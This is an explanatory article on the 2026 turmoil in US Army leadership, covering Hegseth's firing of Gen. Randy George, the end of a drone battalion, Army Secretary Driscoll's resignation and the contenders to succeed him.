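### The dismissal of Randy George

On 2 April, six days after the Times story, Hegseth telephoned George and asked him to retire immediately. An unnamed senior official told Phillips and Friden (*Army chief of staff ordered to retire immediately*, 2026), "It was time for a leadership change in the Army." Parnell confirmed the retirement on the record and thanked George for his decades of service, but gave no reason.

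Chiefs of staff normally serve four years, and George had more than a year left. The United States was at war with Iran, and firing a general in wartime was "nearly without precedent", according to Reuters' *US Army chief of staff fired by Hegseth, sources say* (2026). Hegseth also dismissed Gen. David Hodne, who led the Army's new Transformation and Training Command, and Maj. Gen. William Green, the chief of chaplains.

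The law is much simpler for George than for the colonels. Trump could remove him for any reason or none, and Driscoll had no power to stop it. Hegseth insisted that the president was simply choosing the leaders he wanted, according to AFP's *Hegseth fires top US army general in new shake-up* (2026).

Driscoll may not have known that George would be dismissed. CNN reported that the dismissal surprised senior Army leaders, according to KRDO, a Colorado station that carried the story. Driscoll told a House appropriations subcommittee on 16 April that he heard the news while on holiday with his family in North Carolina. When they got back, they drove straight to George's house. "We walked right in, and we all gave him a hug," he said.

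Driscoll was answering Ed Case, a Hawaii Democrat, who had called George's firing humiliating and cruel and included Driscoll among those responsible. Driscoll called George "an amazing, transformational leader" and said he loved him, but added that under the American system civilian leaders "get to pick the leaders that they want" and people in his position carry out those orders. He then vouched for Gen. Christopher LaNeve, the acting chief of staff, who was sitting beside him. NOTUS's *The Army Secretary and Members of Congress Embrace a Military Leader* noted that Driscoll did not criticise or mention Hegseth.

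Responsible Statecraft went further and wrote that Driscoll had refused to dismiss George, so Hegseth did it while Driscoll was away. This would fit Driscoll's behaviour over Butler and the colonels, but his refusal is much less well established than the dismissal.

Republicans complained as well. Austin Scott of Georgia said Gen. George's removal would have a "chilling effect" on the armed services (Timotija, 2026, *Georgia Republican says ouster of Gen. George will have ‘chilling effect’*). When he asked LaNeve, who had been Hegseth's senior military assistant the year before, why George had been removed, LaNeve told him to ask Hegseth. In May, Joni Ernst of Iowa told Driscoll that the dismissals of George and Hodne were "very unfortunate" when the Army was trying to become leaner and more lethal. Task & Purpose found that George's removal drew considerably more criticism from both parties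 than Hegseth's earlier dismissals had.

An administration official told the New York Post that Hegseth saw Driscoll as a natural successor and was "taking anyone he perceives to be close with Driscoll and going after them". There is something of a pattern, as Defense One (2026) names four generals who worked closely with Driscoll on reform and whom Hegseth eventually pushed out or removed: George, Hodne, the vice chief James Mingus and, later, Christopher Donahue.

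But the rivalry cannot explain the wider purge. Trump fired the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the head of the Navy in February 2025, the month Driscoll took office, and Hegseth later forced out senior Air Force officers who had no obvious connection with Driscoll. George's closeness to Driscoll may well have contributed to his removal, but Hegseth would have had other reasons for it. George had been senior military assistant to Lloyd Austin, Biden's Defense Secretary, and Biden had nominated him as chief of staff, as Washington Examiner's *Hegseth removes Army chief of staff Gen. Randy George* (2026) notes. He had also reportedly opposed Hegseth over the four colonels.

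### Hegseth's case

Hegseth had talked about firing top officers before he took office. "You got to fire the chairman of the Joint Chiefs," he said in a clip that PBS later replayed. As secretary, he told a gathering of senior officers that the military had promoted too many leaders because of race, gender quotas and "historic so-called firsts". He saw the removals as a way to change an institution he believed had gone wrong.

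Hegseth made the same case to Congress at the end of April 2026. He told Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat, that the Army "needed new leadership" and that it was very hard to change the culture of a department "destroyed by the wrong perspectives", according to The Washington Times (2026). When she asked whether George had destroyed a culture, he repeated that the Army had needed new leaders. The next day he told senators that, out of respect for the officers he asked to leave, he never discussed his reasons, and that "we all serve at the pleasure of the president", according to Washington Examiner's *Hegseth declines to specify George’s removal, cites ties to Biden’s military culture* (2026).

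After Driscoll resigned, Hegseth's allies said the two men had never agreed on the "radical transformation" of the Pentagon's culture that Hegseth wanted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hegseth allies believe he and Driscoll were not aligned on ‘radical transformation’* (2026). This is a more ordinary explanation of the quarrel than paranoia. Driscoll needed experienced generals to change what the Army bought and how it was organised, but Hegseth wanted to replace the generals.

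Hegseth's strongest argument is that he has the right to choose commanders. Strickland accepted that senior officers serve at the pleasure of civilian leaders, and Driscoll had told Congress much the same two weeks before. In response to the complaint that he had removed George in the middle of a war, Hegseth asked Strickland where George stood in the operational chain of command. George was not in it, but he was responsible for the readiness of the soldiers whom the combatant commanders were using, so Hegseth's point answers only part of the complaint.

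Citing precedent, Hegseth told the House committee that 197 general officers had lost their posts under President Barack Obama, but the Pentagon had previously called that figure inaccurate, according to International Business Times UK's *Pete Hegseth Fury*.

Hegseth's argument about merit is the hardest to assess because he would not discuss anyone's record. Parnell said that promotions went to those who had earned them and that the process was "apolitical and unbiased". Hegseth told Strickland that his reviews concerned only an officer's performance, but a moment earlier he had complained about "gender and demographic engineering", although she had not mentioned gender. If he believed that boards had promoted weaker officers for demographic reasons, the two statements are consistent, and the officers' files should show that they were weaker.

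The four officers were probably not all women or Black by chance. If women and Black officers made up a third of a list of 38, which is probably a high estimate, four names drawn at random would all come from that group about 1% of the time. This does not prove prejudice, since someone looking for promotions based on diversity would look hardest at women and Black officers. But Hegseth was probably not just removing the officers with the weakest records, unless the board had lowered its standards for women and Black officers, and he has offered no evidence that it did. Reed said that nearly 60% of the generals and admirals dismissed over the previous year were women or Black, in a group where women and minorities make up less than 20%.

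Beynon and Lee found, however, that several women and non-white officers remained on the final list. *Hegseth Removes Black and Female Officers From Promotion List*, an analysis from Georgetown University's institute for women, peace and security (GIWPS), objected to the method as well as the result. Senior military officials could not recall an earlier Defense Secretary removing individual officers from a list that had already been vetted.

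### "No plans to depart or resign"

In the week after George's dismissal, several outlets reported that Hegseth wanted to fire Driscoll too. Trump had recently dismissed his Homeland Security secretary and his attorney general, and a US official told The Hill that the dismissals had made Hegseth more anxious about his own position. According to The Daily Beast, an unnamed Pentagon official also told The Hill that Hegseth's team thought it had "uncovered proof" that Driscoll was a "resistance figure" working against both Hegseth and Trump. Nothing Driscoll had said in public supports this accusation.

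Driscoll said in a statement that he had "no plans to depart or resign". The White House backed him on 7 April, saying that Trump had restored the military's focus on readiness "with the help of leaders like Secretary Driscoll", according to The Deep Dive's *Hegseth Fired Generals Because He Was Afraid Driscoll Would Take His Job*. Punchbowl News' *Appropriators express support for Driscoll* reported that leading House Republicans strongly supported him at the hearing on 16 April.

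Later that month the administration fired the Navy secretary, John Phelan, and speculation about Driscoll resumed. Most in Washington thought Driscoll's friendship with Vance made his job safe, but Axios' *Firing fears ripple through "Mean Girls" Pentagon* (2026) pointed out that Phelan's good personal relationship with Trump had not saved his. Axios' sources also said that Hegseth's standing with Trump's circle remained strong.

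Driscoll was careful before the Senate Armed Services Committee on 12 May. Reed asked whether he had supported withholding the names. Driscoll said that the Army had always followed the rules on promotion boards, and that he did not know why Hegseth had looked at this particular list. Reed then asked whether Driscoll was reviewing the officers' cases himself. Driscoll answered only that he and LaNeve were "advocating for American soldiers every single day". He also said he was excited to follow Trump's and Hegseth's lead on the Army's new fitness test for combat troops.

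Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, asked both men whether they were still getting the best leaders around them. Driscoll said that the Army produced incredible leaders at every level, and that if someone took out 50 of them, "we could replace them immediately". He had lost Butler, George and Hodne in the previous three months, but his answer gave Hegseth a strong defence of the removals.

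## The final months and the resignation, June to September 2026

Driscoll stayed in office for five months after Hegseth dismissed George on 2 April. In that time he lost another ally, Gen. Christopher Donahue, and the acting chief of staff, Gen. Christopher LaNeve, ended a drone experiment that Driscoll had supported. Driscoll resigned in late August and left on 2 September. He gave no public reason, so the accounts of why he resigned and what he told Trump come from anonymous sources.

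### Donahue's retirement

Donahue had commanded the Army's forces in Europe and Africa since December 2024 and also led NATO's land command. He had been with Driscoll in Kyiv in November 2025. Earlier he commanded Delta Force, the Army's elite special operations unit, and then the 82nd Airborne Division. He became widely known through a night-vision photograph of him boarding a plane in Kabul in 2021 as the last American service member to leave Afghanistan. On 23 June, ABC News' *Commander of U.S. Army Europe and Africa set to announce retirement* (2026) reported that he was about to leave and that people in the Army had long seen him as a possible chief of staff.

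The Pentagon confirmed the next day that Donahue would give up his command after 18 months (Sampson, 2026, *Gen. Christopher Donahue to unexpectedly relinquish command of Army Europe and Africa*). Fox News reported that he had submitted his retirement papers at Hegseth's request and would hand over on 2 July (Cirrone, 2026, *Commanding general of the US Army in European and African theater*). Several sources told CBS News that the two men had clashed (*Gen. Chris Donahue set to retire as Army commander*).

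Hegseth could force Donahue out by downgrading his command, because a four-star general without a four-star post has to retire. A US official told ABC News that the Pentagon was about to downgrade the command to three stars as part of Hegseth's effort to reduce the number of generals. But the Army had been without a permanent chief of staff since April, and Donahue was an obvious candidate for that four-star post, so the downgrade doesn't fully explain why he left.

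The Army had ten four-star generals on active duty when Hegseth took office and five by the end of August 2026, according to Michigan Public (2026). Driscoll presumably minded which generals left rather than the reduction itself, since he and George had promised fewer generals in their letter of May 2025. George, James Mingus, David Hodne and Donahue, the four who had worked most closely with him on reform, were all four-star generals.

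Ukraine also lost a supporter when Donahue left. In a farewell message, Oleksandr Syrskyi, the head of Ukraine's armed forces, credited him with saving thousands of Ukrainian lives (Livingstone, 2026, *Kyiv military chief salutes outgoing US Army commander*).

### The end of the drone battalion

On 20 August officials confirmed that LaNeve had ordered a battalion of the 173rd Airborne Brigade, which is based in Italy and Germany, to stop specialising in drones and return to ordinary airborne infantry work. The 600-soldier battalion was formed the previous November to deploy wherever the Army needed drones, according to ABC News' *Army will shut down a unit in Europe* (2026), an Associated Press story. The brigade had been designing and building its own attack drones at a workshop in Italy since at least May 2025. It had also experimented with AI and drones that resist jamming.

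Several reports called this a programme that Driscoll had championed. CBS News' *U.S. Army moves to end drone battalion* makes clear that George and Donahue were the ones who pushed for the battalion itself, and both had gone by August. The battalion's cost does not seem to be public, and officials did not give money as a reason.

Two US officials said LaNeve wanted the battalion to concentrate on its core mission as airborne infantry, and TechRadar's *US Army is phasing out its futuristic drone and robot assault battalion* described the order as part of a "back-to-basics" push. In its public statement, the Army presented the order more as the natural end of an experiment. The soldiers would finish their work after two large exercises in Germany in August and September, then hand over what they had learned to help the Army design future units.

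A third official partly supported this version, telling the Associated Press that the exercises had always been meant as a "culminating event" after which the Army would reconsider the battalion's future. But the official also said most people had expected the battalion to continue while George was in charge. Several current and former officials who spoke to CBS News linked the decision to tension between LaNeve and the officers behind the battalion. It seems likely that the Army would have reviewed the battalion anyway and that the change of leadership decided the result.

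There was a case for LaNeve's order. The Army was trying to give drones to every squad, and if that worked it would have less need for a separate drone battalion, while the 173rd would get 600 paratroopers back. But the timing was awkward because the United States was at war with Iran, whose cheap Shahed drones had killed American troops, brought down an Army helicopter and forced the military to use up scarce interceptors.

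Oddly, LaNeve was able to end the battalion even though Driscoll, his superior, favoured it and had the formal authority to make him keep it. Perhaps Driscoll did not care enough about this one unit to fight for it. More likely, he expected Hegseth to side with LaNeve, who had been Hegseth's senior military assistant, in which case an order to keep the battalion would have achieved nothing.

In the week Driscoll left, senators Jeanne Shaheen (Democrat), Thom Tillis (Republican) and Angus King (independent) and Representative Mike Turner (Republican) sent him and LaNeve a letter expressing "deep concerns" about the order to scrap a specialized Army drone unit (DefenseScoop, *Lawmakers with ‘deep concerns’ press Army leadership*, 2026). They asked for the reasoning behind the order and whether it had come from the Pentagon or the Army (Finley, *Senators say scrapping specialized Army drone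 unit ignored the fact*, 2026).

### When he resigned

On 21 August, the day after the news about the battalion, the press began to report that Driscoll would probably leave. Raw Story's *Hegseth expected to claim another scalp* (2026) cited a report that he would go by the end of the year, if not sooner. The next day, CBS News' *Army Secretary Dan Driscoll considering stepping down, sources say* cited two people familiar with the matter who said he was thinking about leaving. According to Breaking Defense's *Army Secretary Dan Driscoll resigns*, some reports suggested he might leave as early as Labor Day, 7 September.

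The outlets disagree about what happened next. ABC News' *Army secretary frequently warned White House about Hegseth before his departure* (2026), published on Tuesday 1 September, says that Driscoll resigned on Monday of the previous week, 24 August, and spoke with Trump when he did so. If ABC is right, he quit on the same day he issued a major order, his directive on open interfaces.

NOTUS's *Army Secretary to Step Down After Months of Tension With Hegseth* instead reports that he submitted his resignation on Monday 31 August, the day the Wall Street Journal broke the story. *Driscoll offers no reason for his exit as Army secretary* (Finley and Jalonick, 2026) also places it in that week. Both accounts seem to rely on an Army official who said that Driscoll had talked to Trump about "the current state of the Army" and handed in his resignation. The official's quoted words don't include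 a date, and reporters may have assumed that Driscoll had only just resigned when the news broke.

ABC's date is probably the better one because it is more specific, and Raw Story's *Trump quietly begged Army secretary to stay through midterms* (2026), relaying another outlet, also puts Driscoll's meeting with Trump in the week before the announcement. The two versions may not conflict, since Driscoll could have told Trump on 24 August and finished the paperwork a week later. Fox News at first reported that the White House had not yet accepted the resignation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Army Secretary Dan Driscoll resigns after monthslong rift with Hegseth*.

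CBS News' *Army Secretary Dan Driscoll resigns after friction with Hegseth* reported on 31 August that the White House had confirmed the departure. The statement from White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly praised Driscoll but did not say that he was leaving, and Malay Mail (2026) noted that she "did not deny" the Journal's report. The Pentagon referred reporters' questions to the Army, which referred them to the White House.

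Late on 1 September, Driscoll posted on X that Wednesday 2 September would be his last full day. A defence official had told Breaking Defense that he would work until Thursday, but Driscoll's own announcement is the better evidence. Trump named an acting successor on Thursday 3 September.

### What he told Trump

The Army official said the conversation was about "the current state of the Army". This is the least detailed account, and more outlets obtained it than any other. Ravid and Demarest (2026) add in the Axios article *Why Army Secretary Dan Driscoll resigned* that Driscoll expressed concerns.

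Two sources familiar with Driscoll's conversation with Trump confirmed to ABC News that it took place. One of them said Driscoll told Trump that Hegseth was damaging the Army by removing some of its most experienced leaders in a chaotic way, often without explaining why, and that this left fewer officers to choose from for future senior commands. The source said Trump appeared surprised by the extent of the problem.

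This description comes from one unnamed person who evidently sympathised with Driscoll. The complaint is easy to believe because it matches what Driscoll had reportedly been telling the White House for some time. Trump's surprise is harder to assess. George's dismissal had been front-page news, and Trump himself had fired the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. But Hegseth had removed or sidelined more than two dozen senior officers by then, by ABC's count, and Trump might well have known about the famous ones without knowing the total. He may also just have been polite to a man who was leaving.

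A White House official told Ravid and Demarest that Driscoll was asked to stay until after the midterm elections on 3 November and replied that he felt it was time to go. The official did not say who asked him. According to the report that Raw Story relayed, Trump made the request at their meeting. The headline says that Trump "begged" him, but the article says only that he asked.

The request is among the more credible details because it was reported by the White House side, which had little to gain by revealing that Driscoll had turned the president down. The request also makes it unlikely that Trump forced him out, even though some headlines that month counted Driscoll as another of Hegseth's victims. But it would have kept Driscoll in place for only about two more months, sparing the administration an awkward resignation just before an election. Nothing in these accounts suggests that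 Trump offered to restrain Hegseth.

### The warnings to the White House

Sources told ABC News that before his conversation with Trump, Driscoll had repeatedly warned the White House, including Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, about firings of senior officers that seemed indiscriminate. He had also warned about Hegseth's attempts to keep officers from reaching the highest ranks after the Army had thoroughly vetted them.

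The sources did not say when the warnings began. In April an unnamed Pentagon official had claimed that Hegseth's team had proof that Driscoll was working against Hegseth and Trump. If Driscoll was already criticising Hegseth to Wiles by then, the "paranoia" that other officials saw in Hegseth had a factual basis. Driscoll would still not have been disloyal to Trump, because he was raising his concerns with the president's own chief of staff rather than leaking them to Congress.

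Breaking Defense, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Hegseth was also unhappy when Driscoll began arranging for Trump and Vance to meet soldiers and discuss further Army reform. Driscoll was a possible successor, so if Hegseth feared for his job, he probably disliked seeing him arrange meetings with the president.

The administration pushed back on ABC's story. Kelly said that Trump "has complete trust in Secretary Hegseth, who is doing an incredible job", and that the results of recent operations, including the war with Iran, "speak for themselves". Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said that Hegseth speaks with the president every day and "takes great pride in keeping the White House informed", apparently in answer to the claim that Trump had been surprised. Neither denied that Driscoll had warned Wiles or disputed ABC's account of the conversation with Trump.

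### Why he left

Ravid and Demarest write that Driscoll resigned mainly because he felt that his modernisation projects were being blocked and because Hegseth's firing of senior generals had created chaos. They cite no source for either reason. Driscoll has confirmed neither, and his only public statement as he left suggests otherwise.

In his post on X, Driscoll called it "the honor of a lifetime" to serve under Trump and Hegseth. The Washington Examiner's *Army Secretary Dan Driscoll praises ousted senior leader* reports that he used the same phrase about serving under Trump in April, when he said he had no plans to resign. In the post, he also thanked soldiers, their families and the Army's civilian staff for helping to modernise the service, and added that "we could not have made the progress we did" without Hegseth's support.

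Departing officials nearly always thank their bosses, so the post is weak evidence about Driscoll's motives. But the sentence about Hegseth's support has some truth to it, because the two men mostly agreed on what the Army should buy and how. Hegseth had ordered the Army's reorganisation, set the target of drones in every squad and promoted the fast route for software that Driscoll later made compulsory.

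That weakens the claim that modernisation was blocked. Driscoll signed two of his most ambitious directives in his last six weeks, and nobody is reported to have stopped him. Some of his projects had stalled for reasons unrelated to Hegseth. The Army's depots could not make as many drones as he wanted, and House appropriators restored money for weapons he had tried to cut. The clearest examples of obstruction are Hegseth's remark in May that parts of the initiative needed another look, and LaNeve's order to the drone battalion. Sampson reported that in October, after Driscoll had left, LaNeve told defence companies, "We are not walking away from modernization." He would naturally say so to suppliers, but he also renamed one of the Army's main commands after autonomous systems, which suggests he did not oppose drones.

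Driscoll's grievance over the dismissals is better documented. He had refused to remove four colonels from a promotion list, publicly praised George after Hegseth fired him, and taken the matter to Wiles and then to Trump. Michigan Public described personnel disputes as the main but not the only cause of his disagreements with Hegseth. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told reporters he was hearing, like everybody else, that Driscoll "was frustrated with some of his top generals being released".

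One difficulty with this reason is that Driscoll had told Congress in the spring that civilian leaders may choose their generals and that the Army could immediately replace 50 of its leaders. Yet according to ABC, he told Trump in August that the Army was running short of officers for its top commands. He may have changed his mind over the summer, when Donahue also left, but more likely he had been publicly defending a policy he already opposed.

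The timing also makes it harder to attribute Driscoll's resignation to the firings. If they had driven him out, he might have gone in April over George, or in June over Donahue. Instead, he resigned within days of the news about the battalion. That does not prove the battalion was the cause, since sources had probably been hearing about his frustration for weeks, and people often resign after complaints have built up over a long time.

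Fox News, as relayed by the Washington Examiner, reported that Driscoll resigned over the Army's transformation and readiness, and that Hegseth had blocked both by firing the generals responsible for them. On this account, the various reasons given for the resignation were mostly one reason, and the record fits it well. Hodne had led the command that designs future units, George had run the whole programme with Driscoll, and George and Donahue had pushed for the drone battalion. Removing them could have blocked Driscoll's projects even if Hegseth neither cancelled the projects nor meant to harm them.

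The Week (2026), an Indian news magazine, gives two further explanations without naming its sources. The first is that Driscoll resigned partly to protect his allies in the Army from further pressure. This makes sense if Hegseth was targeting officers because they were close to Driscoll, as one administration official had claimed in the spring, but Driscoll's departure also left those allies without a defender. The second, from Pentagon officials, is that Driscoll had been too timid in asserting civilian control and had let his own generals sideline him. This is hard to reconcile with the accusation from Hegseth's side in April that Driscoll was leading a resistance, and the general who most visibly overrode him, LaNeve, held his job only because Hegseth had fired George.

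### Reactions

The White House praised both men. Kelly credited Driscoll with "outstanding leadership during historic military operations" and said that the Army was "more powerful than ever" thanks to his work alongside Trump and Hegseth. A day or so later, she said that Trump had complete trust in Hegseth.

Vance, Driscoll's friend and former boss, does not appear to have commented publicly on the resignation in the first days. On the Monday the news broke, he was speaking at a campaign event in Michigan. Falconer and Lotz (2026) noted in *Army Secretary Dan Driscoll resigns from post* that Vance's friendship had given Driscoll some protection, but some US officials told Ravid and Demarest that it was also part of why Hegseth distrusted Driscoll.

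Tillis, a Republican from Driscoll's home state of North Carolina, was the harshest critic in his party. He urged Trump to find a Pentagon leader who would "retain and empower our military talent rather than diminish it". He wrote that a Defense Secretary with the right priorities would be fighting to keep people like Driscoll and the many generals and admirals Hegseth had forced into retirement. Tillis had cast a crucial vote to confirm Hegseth in 2025, after hesitating until the last moments. He was about to retire from the Senate, so he risked little politically by saying this.

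Other Republicans praised Driscoll without attacking Hegseth. Steve Womack of Arkansas, a former National Guard officer, called him "a transformative leader" who had brought common sense and discipline to the department, according to Fortune's *‘Pentagon right now is, in some cases, rudderless’* (2026). Brian Mast of Florida, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, defended Hegseth, saying he had "every authority" to choose the people he thought best equipped for their jobs.

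Democrats saw the resignation as a sign of Hegseth's poor leadership. Senator Jack Reed accused him of building a culture "where dissent is punished and competence is secondary to personal allegiance", and pointed out that hundreds of thousands of soldiers were deployed around the world. Representative Jason Crow called the Pentagon "in some cases, rudderless" and thought it unfortunate that somebody like Driscoll "can't last in this administration". Officials told ABC News that some of Driscoll's popularity in Congress came from the contrast with Hegseth, but his policies also won him support. Even Elizabeth Warren, who had questioned him at his confirmation hearing about the revolving door, praised his work on the Army's right to repair its own equipment, according to The Week.

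The criticism had more force because American aircraft had just resumed strikes on Iran, and the Army now had no Senate-confirmed secretary or chief of staff. Rounds predicted that senators would have serious questions for the Pentagon when they returned to Washington in two weeks. When reporters asked whether he still had confidence in Hegseth, he answered, "It's a matter of whether or not the president is."

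## Who led the Army after Driscoll

Driscoll's departure on 2 September 2026 left the Army without a Senate-confirmed secretary or chief of staff, because nobody had permanently replaced Gen. Randy George as chief of staff since April. The United States was six months into a war with Iran, which had contributed to a shortage of interceptors for the Army's Patriot and THAAD missile-defence systems. The Pentagon was also trying to persuade Congress to approve a $1.5 trillion defence budget.

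Several Republicans who rarely criticise the administration complained to reporters the day after the news broke, according to Roll Call's *Hawks lament Pentagon ‘churn’ after Army secretary’s resignation* (2026). "I'm tired of all the churn. I want to see some stability," said Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee. Ken Calvert of California, who chairs the House subcommittee on defence spending, wanted a good replacement as quickly as possible. Rob Wittman of Virginia worried less about the Navy, which had lost its own secretary in April, because the Senate had confirmed its top admiral. Trent Kelly of Mississippi was unconcerned and said the Army was "designed for leaders to replace leaders".

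Kelly had a point, as the Army still had senior people whom the Senate had vetted for other posts. The Senate had confirmed Gen. Christopher LaNeve as vice chief of staff before he began standing in for George, and Mike Obadal as under secretary, the Army's second-highest civilian. But temporary leaders are a handicap for a programme like Driscoll's, which needed several years of budgets and a secretary who would stay to defend them.

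### Adam Telle and the law on vacancies

On the evening of 3 September, Trump named Adam Telle acting secretary, "effective immediately". Telle had been the assistant secretary of the Army for civil works since August 2025. In that job he oversaw the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences and issues some environmental permits.

Adam Telle had spent most of his career working in Congress. He worked for Senator Thad Cochran of Mississippi for ten years, ran the staff of the Senate subcommittee that funds the Department of Homeland Security, and was chief of staff to Senator Bill Hagerty of Tennessee from 2021 to 2025. In between, he spent 18 months as Trump's chief liaison to the Senate, according to ABC News' *Trump names Adam Telle as acting Army secretary* (2026).

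Normally Obadal would have stepped in, and Sampson (2026), in *Adam Telle, former Senate staffer, now acting Army secretary*, called Trump's choice unconventional. It was legal, though. The Army's own succession law puts the under secretary first only until the president chooses somebody else. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 then limits his choice, for most posts that need Senate confirmation, to three groups:

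- the "first assistant" to the vacant post, who takes over by default (for the Army Secretary, the under secretary)
- anyone whom the Senate has already confirmed for another post
- a senior employee who has worked in the same agency for at least 90 of the previous 365 days

Telle belonged to the second group because the Senate had confirmed him for civil works, so he needed no new vote.

An acting secretary can serve for 210 days from the start of the vacancy, according to NOTUS's *Hegseth Is Weighing a Controversial Pentagon Spokesperson for the Army’s Top Job*. Counted from 2 September, Telle's 210 days end around 31 March 2027. If Trump nominates someone else for the permanent job, Telle can stay on while the Senate considers the nomination. But if Trump nominates Telle, Telle has to give up the acting role, because the Federal Vacancies Reform Act bars most people from filling a post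 temporarily while they are the nominee for it.

Trump gave no reason for passing over Obadal, beyond calling Telle "a Great Patriot, who is respected by all". Obadal, a former special operations officer and defence-industry executive, would need a waiver from Congress to take the job permanently, because he left the military in 2022 and former regular officers must wait seven years (NOTUS gives it as five). But the rule doesn't explain why he could not fill in for a few months, and NOTUS treated him as the usual stand-in.

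Telle's knowledge of the Senate is a more likely explanation. The administration needed senators to pass a budget and confirm two Army leaders. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said Trump had made "an excellent choice", according to Breaking Defense's *Trump taps Adam Telle as acting Army secretary* (2026). Hegseth called Telle "strong and whip smart". Telle had much less obvious experience with weapons and combat units, which were Driscoll's main concerns. His work that summer had included approving a company's plan to reroute an oil pipeline in Wisconsin.

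### Hegseth's candidate

According to CBS News' *Hegseth favors Sean Parnell for Army secretary, sources say*, several senior officials said Hegseth had told people close to him that he wanted Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, as the permanent secretary. The Hill had reported that Parnell was on the shortlist the week before Driscoll's resignation became public.

Parnell was a former Army officer who had spent 16 months in Afghanistan, where he earned two Bronze Stars and a Purple Heart. He suffered a brain injury there that led to his medical retirement, and he wrote about the deployment in a memoir, *Outlaw Platoon*. *Meet Sean Parnell, Pentagon's Chief Spokesperson* (Ventura, 2026) also notes that he backed Marco Rubio against Trump in 2016. In Semafor's *Parnell emerging as top contender for Army secretary* (2026), an administration official said that after so many changes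 of leadership, the White House liked the idea of someone who had been in the Pentagon from the start, and that there would be "no learning curve". That last claim is generous, because a spokesman learns how a department works without having to run it. Driscoll, too, had never managed anything so large when he became secretary.

Former Pentagon officials told NOTUS that Parnell would meet significant resistance in the Senate, including from some Republicans. They gave several reasons:

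- **Partisanship.** Critics saw him as too political and too close to Hegseth. He was leading a review of the withdrawal from Afghanistan that they considered one-sided.
- **The press.** He was combative with journalists, and in June 2026 the Pentagon shut reporters out of its press office by declaring it a classified area.
- **Allegations of domestic abuse.** His estranged wife made these during divorce proceedings, and he called them baseless. He dropped out of a Senate race in Pennsylvania after losing a dispute over custody of their children. A Pentagon official told Semafor that a judge had denied the filing containing the allegations and had not found them sufficiently credible.

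Semafor reported that Republican defence hawks liked Driscoll, which would make it harder to replace him with an ally of the man he had clashed with.

None of these reports names a Republican senator who opposed Parnell, so the resistance was mostly a prediction by anonymous officials. The prediction was plausible, because Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had said in July that he no longer had confidence in Hegseth, was unlikely to welcome Hegseth's spokesman as head of the Army.

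Parnell did not publicly say whether he wanted the job. When reporters asked, unnamed senior officials told NOTUS, Semafor and Ventura that he was "100% focused" on his current job, which did not rule out his interest. According to *At Least Four Candidates Compete To Fill Vacant Army Secretary Role* (Prior, 2026), one former official told NOTUS that Parnell had floated his own name over the past year, and a Pentagon official said in early September that Parnell had recently been in touch with the White House about the post.

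Trump could have made Parnell acting secretary without a Senate vote. NOTUS first reported that Parnell was ineligible, then corrected itself. Even so, Telle's appointment is only weak evidence that Trump had doubts about Parnell. Parnell would have had to step down as acting secretary as soon as Trump nominated him for the permanent job, so if Trump wanted Parnell permanently, he had a good reason to let someone else fill in.

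### The other names

Brian Mast, the Florida congressman who had defended Hegseth's personnel changes, was the other name that came up most. He met Hegseth around the time of Driscoll's resignation. Semafor's sources said the meeting was about the Army job, though Mast suggested it was routine. "I'm glad that they're thinking about me," he said. Rogers thought Mast could do the job well. The administration official who had recommended Parnell argued that Mast would "fracture the base" before the midterm elections because some of Trump's supporters disliked Mast's public backing of the Israeli government. This official was promoting a rival and may have exaggerated the objection somewhat.

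At least four more people came up in early September:

- Obadal, who did not seem to be campaigning for the job
- Marc Andersen, the Army's comptroller, who had worked in venture capital, as Driscoll had
- Derrick Anderson, the Pentagon official responsible for special operations policy
- Sam Brown, an official at the Department of Veterans Affairs who had twice run unsuccessfully for the Senate in Nevada

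White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, not Hegseth, was leading the search for a nominee. Driscoll had reportedly complained to her about the dismissals. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly said Trump would announce a nominee "at a time and place of his choosing" and called what anonymous sources were telling reporters "mere speculation".

Three months later, Trump does not appear to have chosen anyone, and Telle is still acting secretary as of 5 December 2026. The Navy is further along, as its nominee, Hung Cao, had his hearing on 17 November (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To consider the nomination of*, 2026), nearly seven months after the administration fired his predecessor.

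### LaNeve's nomination

Trump formally nominated LaNeve as Army chief of staff on the day of Cao's hearing, according to ABC News' *Trump nominates LaNeve as top Army officer* (2026). LaNeve had already been doing the job for seven and a half months.

The delay in nominating LaNeve had a political cause. In early September, Breaking Defense noted reports that members of both parties had concerns about his credentials. Pentagon spokesman Parnell said that LaNeve had Hegseth's "complete and total trust" and that officials were working with senators to find "the optimal moment" to submit his name. They also faced little legal pressure to hurry. When the chief's post is empty, the vice chief performs its duties until a successor takes over, and the 210-day limit on civilian stand-ins does not apply, so Hegseth could keep LaNeve in charge without risking a Senate vote.

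LaNeve's record is not obviously weak, but he had spent little time at the top. U.S. Army lists 36 years of service, including command of the 82nd Airborne Division and of Eighth Army in South Korea. Breaking Defense's *Senate confirms LaNeve to be next Army Vice Chief* reports that he was still a three-star general when the Senate approved him. He became vice chief on 6 February 2026 and was acting chief less than two months later. Senators who accepted him as George's deputy could reasonably see LaNeve differently once Hegseth had fired George and put his own former aide in charge.

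The Senate usually confirms the heads of the armed services easily, but officials told The New York Times that LaNeve might not have the votes, according to Inquisitr's *Trump nominates Gen. Christopher LaNeve as Army chief of staff* (2026). The Senate does not seem to have held a hearing or a vote on him by 5 December. If it rejects him, he would still be vice chief and could presumably keep standing in until Trump finds someone else.

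A new detail about George's dismissal also emerged with the nomination. On 28 March, Army helicopters made an unauthorised flight near the Tennessee home of the musician Kid Rock. According to Inquisitr, the Guardian reported that George pressed for an official inquiry and Hegseth blocked it. Hegseth fired George five days after the flight, but the timing does not show that the flight led to the firing, since the two men had reportedly already fallen out over the four colonels.

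### What has happened to the reforms

Some of Driscoll's reforms have fared better than others since he left, but the last clear report on several of them is from before his departure.

| Reform | Latest position | Dated source |
|---|---|---|
| Drone battalion in Europe | Ended on LaNeve's orders | ABC News, 3 September 2026 |
| New command for designing future forces | Continued, with "Autonomous Systems" added to its name | Sampson, October 2026 |
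| Drones from Army depots | Shrunk from mass production to a partnership with companies | Defense Daily, March 2026 |
| Helicopter cuts | In doubt after Hegseth said parts of the reorganisation needed another look | Fox News, May 2026 |
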